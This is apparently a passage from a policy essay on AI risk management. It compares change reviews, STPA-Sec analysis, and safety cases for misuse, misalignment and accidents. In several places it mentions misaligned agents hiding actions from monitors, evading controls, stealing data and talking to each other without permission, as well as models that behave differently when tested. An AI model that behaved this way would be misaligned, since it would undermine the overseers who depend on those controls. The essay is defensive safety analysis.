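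The duty to review changes transfers to AI better than the rest of the nuclear system. Switching off safeguards for a test is a planned change, and so is giving contractors access through a new platform. But a developer may update its models, tools and settings many times a day, so it would have to reserve full reviews for changes that affect important safeguards and automate the other reviews. A review also catches only the changes that people recognise, so a company has to test its filters regularly to find one that nobody knows is off, for example by sending a harmless message that the filter should block.

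### One method for errors and attacks

Some systems engineers have gone further than coordination and analysed accidents and attacks with a single method. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures to control a system, instead of looking only for broken parts. In 2013 she and William Young proposed a version for security called STPA-Sec. In outline, the analysts:

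1. list the losses that nobody would accept, such as a long blackout
2. identify the conditions that could lead to those losses, such as an agent sending unsafe commands to the grid
3. map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information they receive
4. examine how each control action could be dangerous: because it is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough
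5. work out how this could happen, through either an error or an attack

In an AI system, one control action would be a monitor's command to pause an agent. The command might be missing because an employee switched off the monitor, an attacker flooded it with false alarms, or the agent hid what it was doing. Analysts start with the missing command and then look for causes, so they don't have to decide in advance whether the case is an accident, misuse or misalignment.

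This makes the method good at finding mixed cases, but it doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so a company still needs other evidence to decide which to address first. The method also depends on an accurate map of the system. In the Hugging Face incident, agents communicated with one another without permission, through connections that a map of the intended controls would probably have left out. Analysts would have to update the map with what the agents actually did.

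### Safety cases for misuse and misalignment

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Neither definition refers to the cause of harm. But *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use, in the conditions it was designed for, and not from attacks on it. Developers therefore have to adapt the method before applying it to misuse.

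Three published templates and examples of AI safety cases show how the arguments differ. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) covers offensive cyber capabilities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers an AI assistant that could help someone cause harm. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) covers an agent that might leak sensitive data from inside an AI company.

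| | Cyber inability | Misuse safeguards | Control of a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk | Safeguards make misuse difficult enough to keep the risk low | The agent can't get data past the company's controls |
| Main evidence | Tests on tasks that stand in for real attacks | How much effort testers need to get around the safeguards | Attempts by models that testers deliberately built to steal data |
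| Main weakness | The tests may miss some of the model's ability | Real attackers may find an easier method | The real agent may be better at evasion than the test models |

The control case rests on evidence about whether the agent could steal data if it tried, so it doesn't require proof that the agent has good aims. This evidence looks much like the evidence about misuse, which weakens the argument that assessing misalignment always requires evidence of propensity. The similarity is limited because testers who build a hostile model have to guess how a real misaligned model would behave, whereas they can test safeguards against misuse by doing what a criminal would do.

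Accidents also matter in the control case, because one of its claims is that the controls will work at least as well in real use as in testing. An outage like the one in the worked example would make that claim false. None of the three cases focuses on honest mistakes by the model, although the method came from industries where accidents are a central concern.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case for both of its groups before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. It is unclear how convincing these cases will be. OpenAI describes them as a goal and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each increase in AI capability brings new complexity.

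Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is more pessimistic. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. He expects companies under commercial pressure to produce confusing arguments and continue with "a stamp of approval". This objection is strongest for misalignment, where the evidence may depend on the behaviour of a model that knows it is being tested. It is weaker for misuse, because outsiders can attack the safeguards and report how long they took to break.

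Westover also objects that a safety case for releasing a model can leave out theft. Someone could steal the model, or the methods for making it, before release, and a case that covers only misuse by customers and misalignment after release would miss this. The company needs to decide which activities its case covers as well as which causes.

### A shared list with separate evidence

A middle course would use one list of hazards and one review of safeguards, but gather separate evidence for each cause. For the blackout, a developer could divide the work as follows:

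| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Could criminals use the model to cause it? | Tests of how much the model helps attackers and how hard its safeguards are to break |
| Could the model attack the grid on its own initiative? | Tests of its tendencies, its ability to evade monitors, and the controls on what it can reach |
| Could it cause a blackout by mistake? | Error rates on realistic grid tasks, and records of near misses |
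| Do the safeguards work together? | How often each one is off, whether one fault or trick defeats several, and who must approve a change |

Specialists could still use their own methods and protect sensitive details. They would need to combine what they know only to answer the last question. For that, they would have to share how reliable each safeguard is and any planned changes to it, but not working jailbreaks or instructions for an attack.

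This approach keeps the depth of specialist research. A misuse team could learn a lot from GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which surveys five practices for preventing attacks by non-state groups: filtering training data, further training, monitoring, access control, and testing before release. But evidence that a monitor catches criminals doesn't show that it catches a model trying to hide its behaviour, so the joint review shouldn't apply a result for one cause to another without further testing.

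A shared list also lets a company check the total risk. Suppose it will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model causes a blackout. Three teams, working separately on misuse, misalignment and accidents, might each report a chance of 0.8 in 1,000. Each estimate would be within the limit, but the total would be about 2.4 in 1,000. In practice, the company may have a reasonable estimate of the error rate for accidents and only rough judgements about the other two causes. It should then consider the sum but also report the three estimates separately, because the sum alone wouldn't show how uncertain each one is.

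Some existing schemes contain parts of this approach. At its threshold for automated research, Anthropic asks for separate arguments about users, insiders and models. The EU chapter has a shared list and a single process, but it doesn't require signatories to examine each cause separately. The schemes mainly lack an explicit place for accidents and a duty to check how changing one safeguard affects the others.

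*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would add a common hazard scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal agencies and national laboratories would set the levels and the safeguards for each, test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The proposal is modelled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels.

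A scale of this kind would make companies' ratings easier to compare, but it would have to reflect that danger is not a fixed property of a model. A nuclear facility's hazard category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, whereas the danger from an AI model depends partly on its tendencies, its users and what it can access, all of which may change quickly. The proposal's three hazards also leave out ordinary accidents, such as a dosing error repeated across hundreds of hospitals.

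The middle course also has drawbacks. Someone must have the authority to delay a test or release when the teams disagree, and a small developer may not have three teams. The review could also become a form that people sign without thinking. There appears to be no direct comparison showing that the middle course prevents more harm than fully separate or fully joint analysis. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's missing filters are reasons to start with the easiest part, which is to list important safeguards, test regularly that each one is on, and require a second opinion before anyone switches one off.
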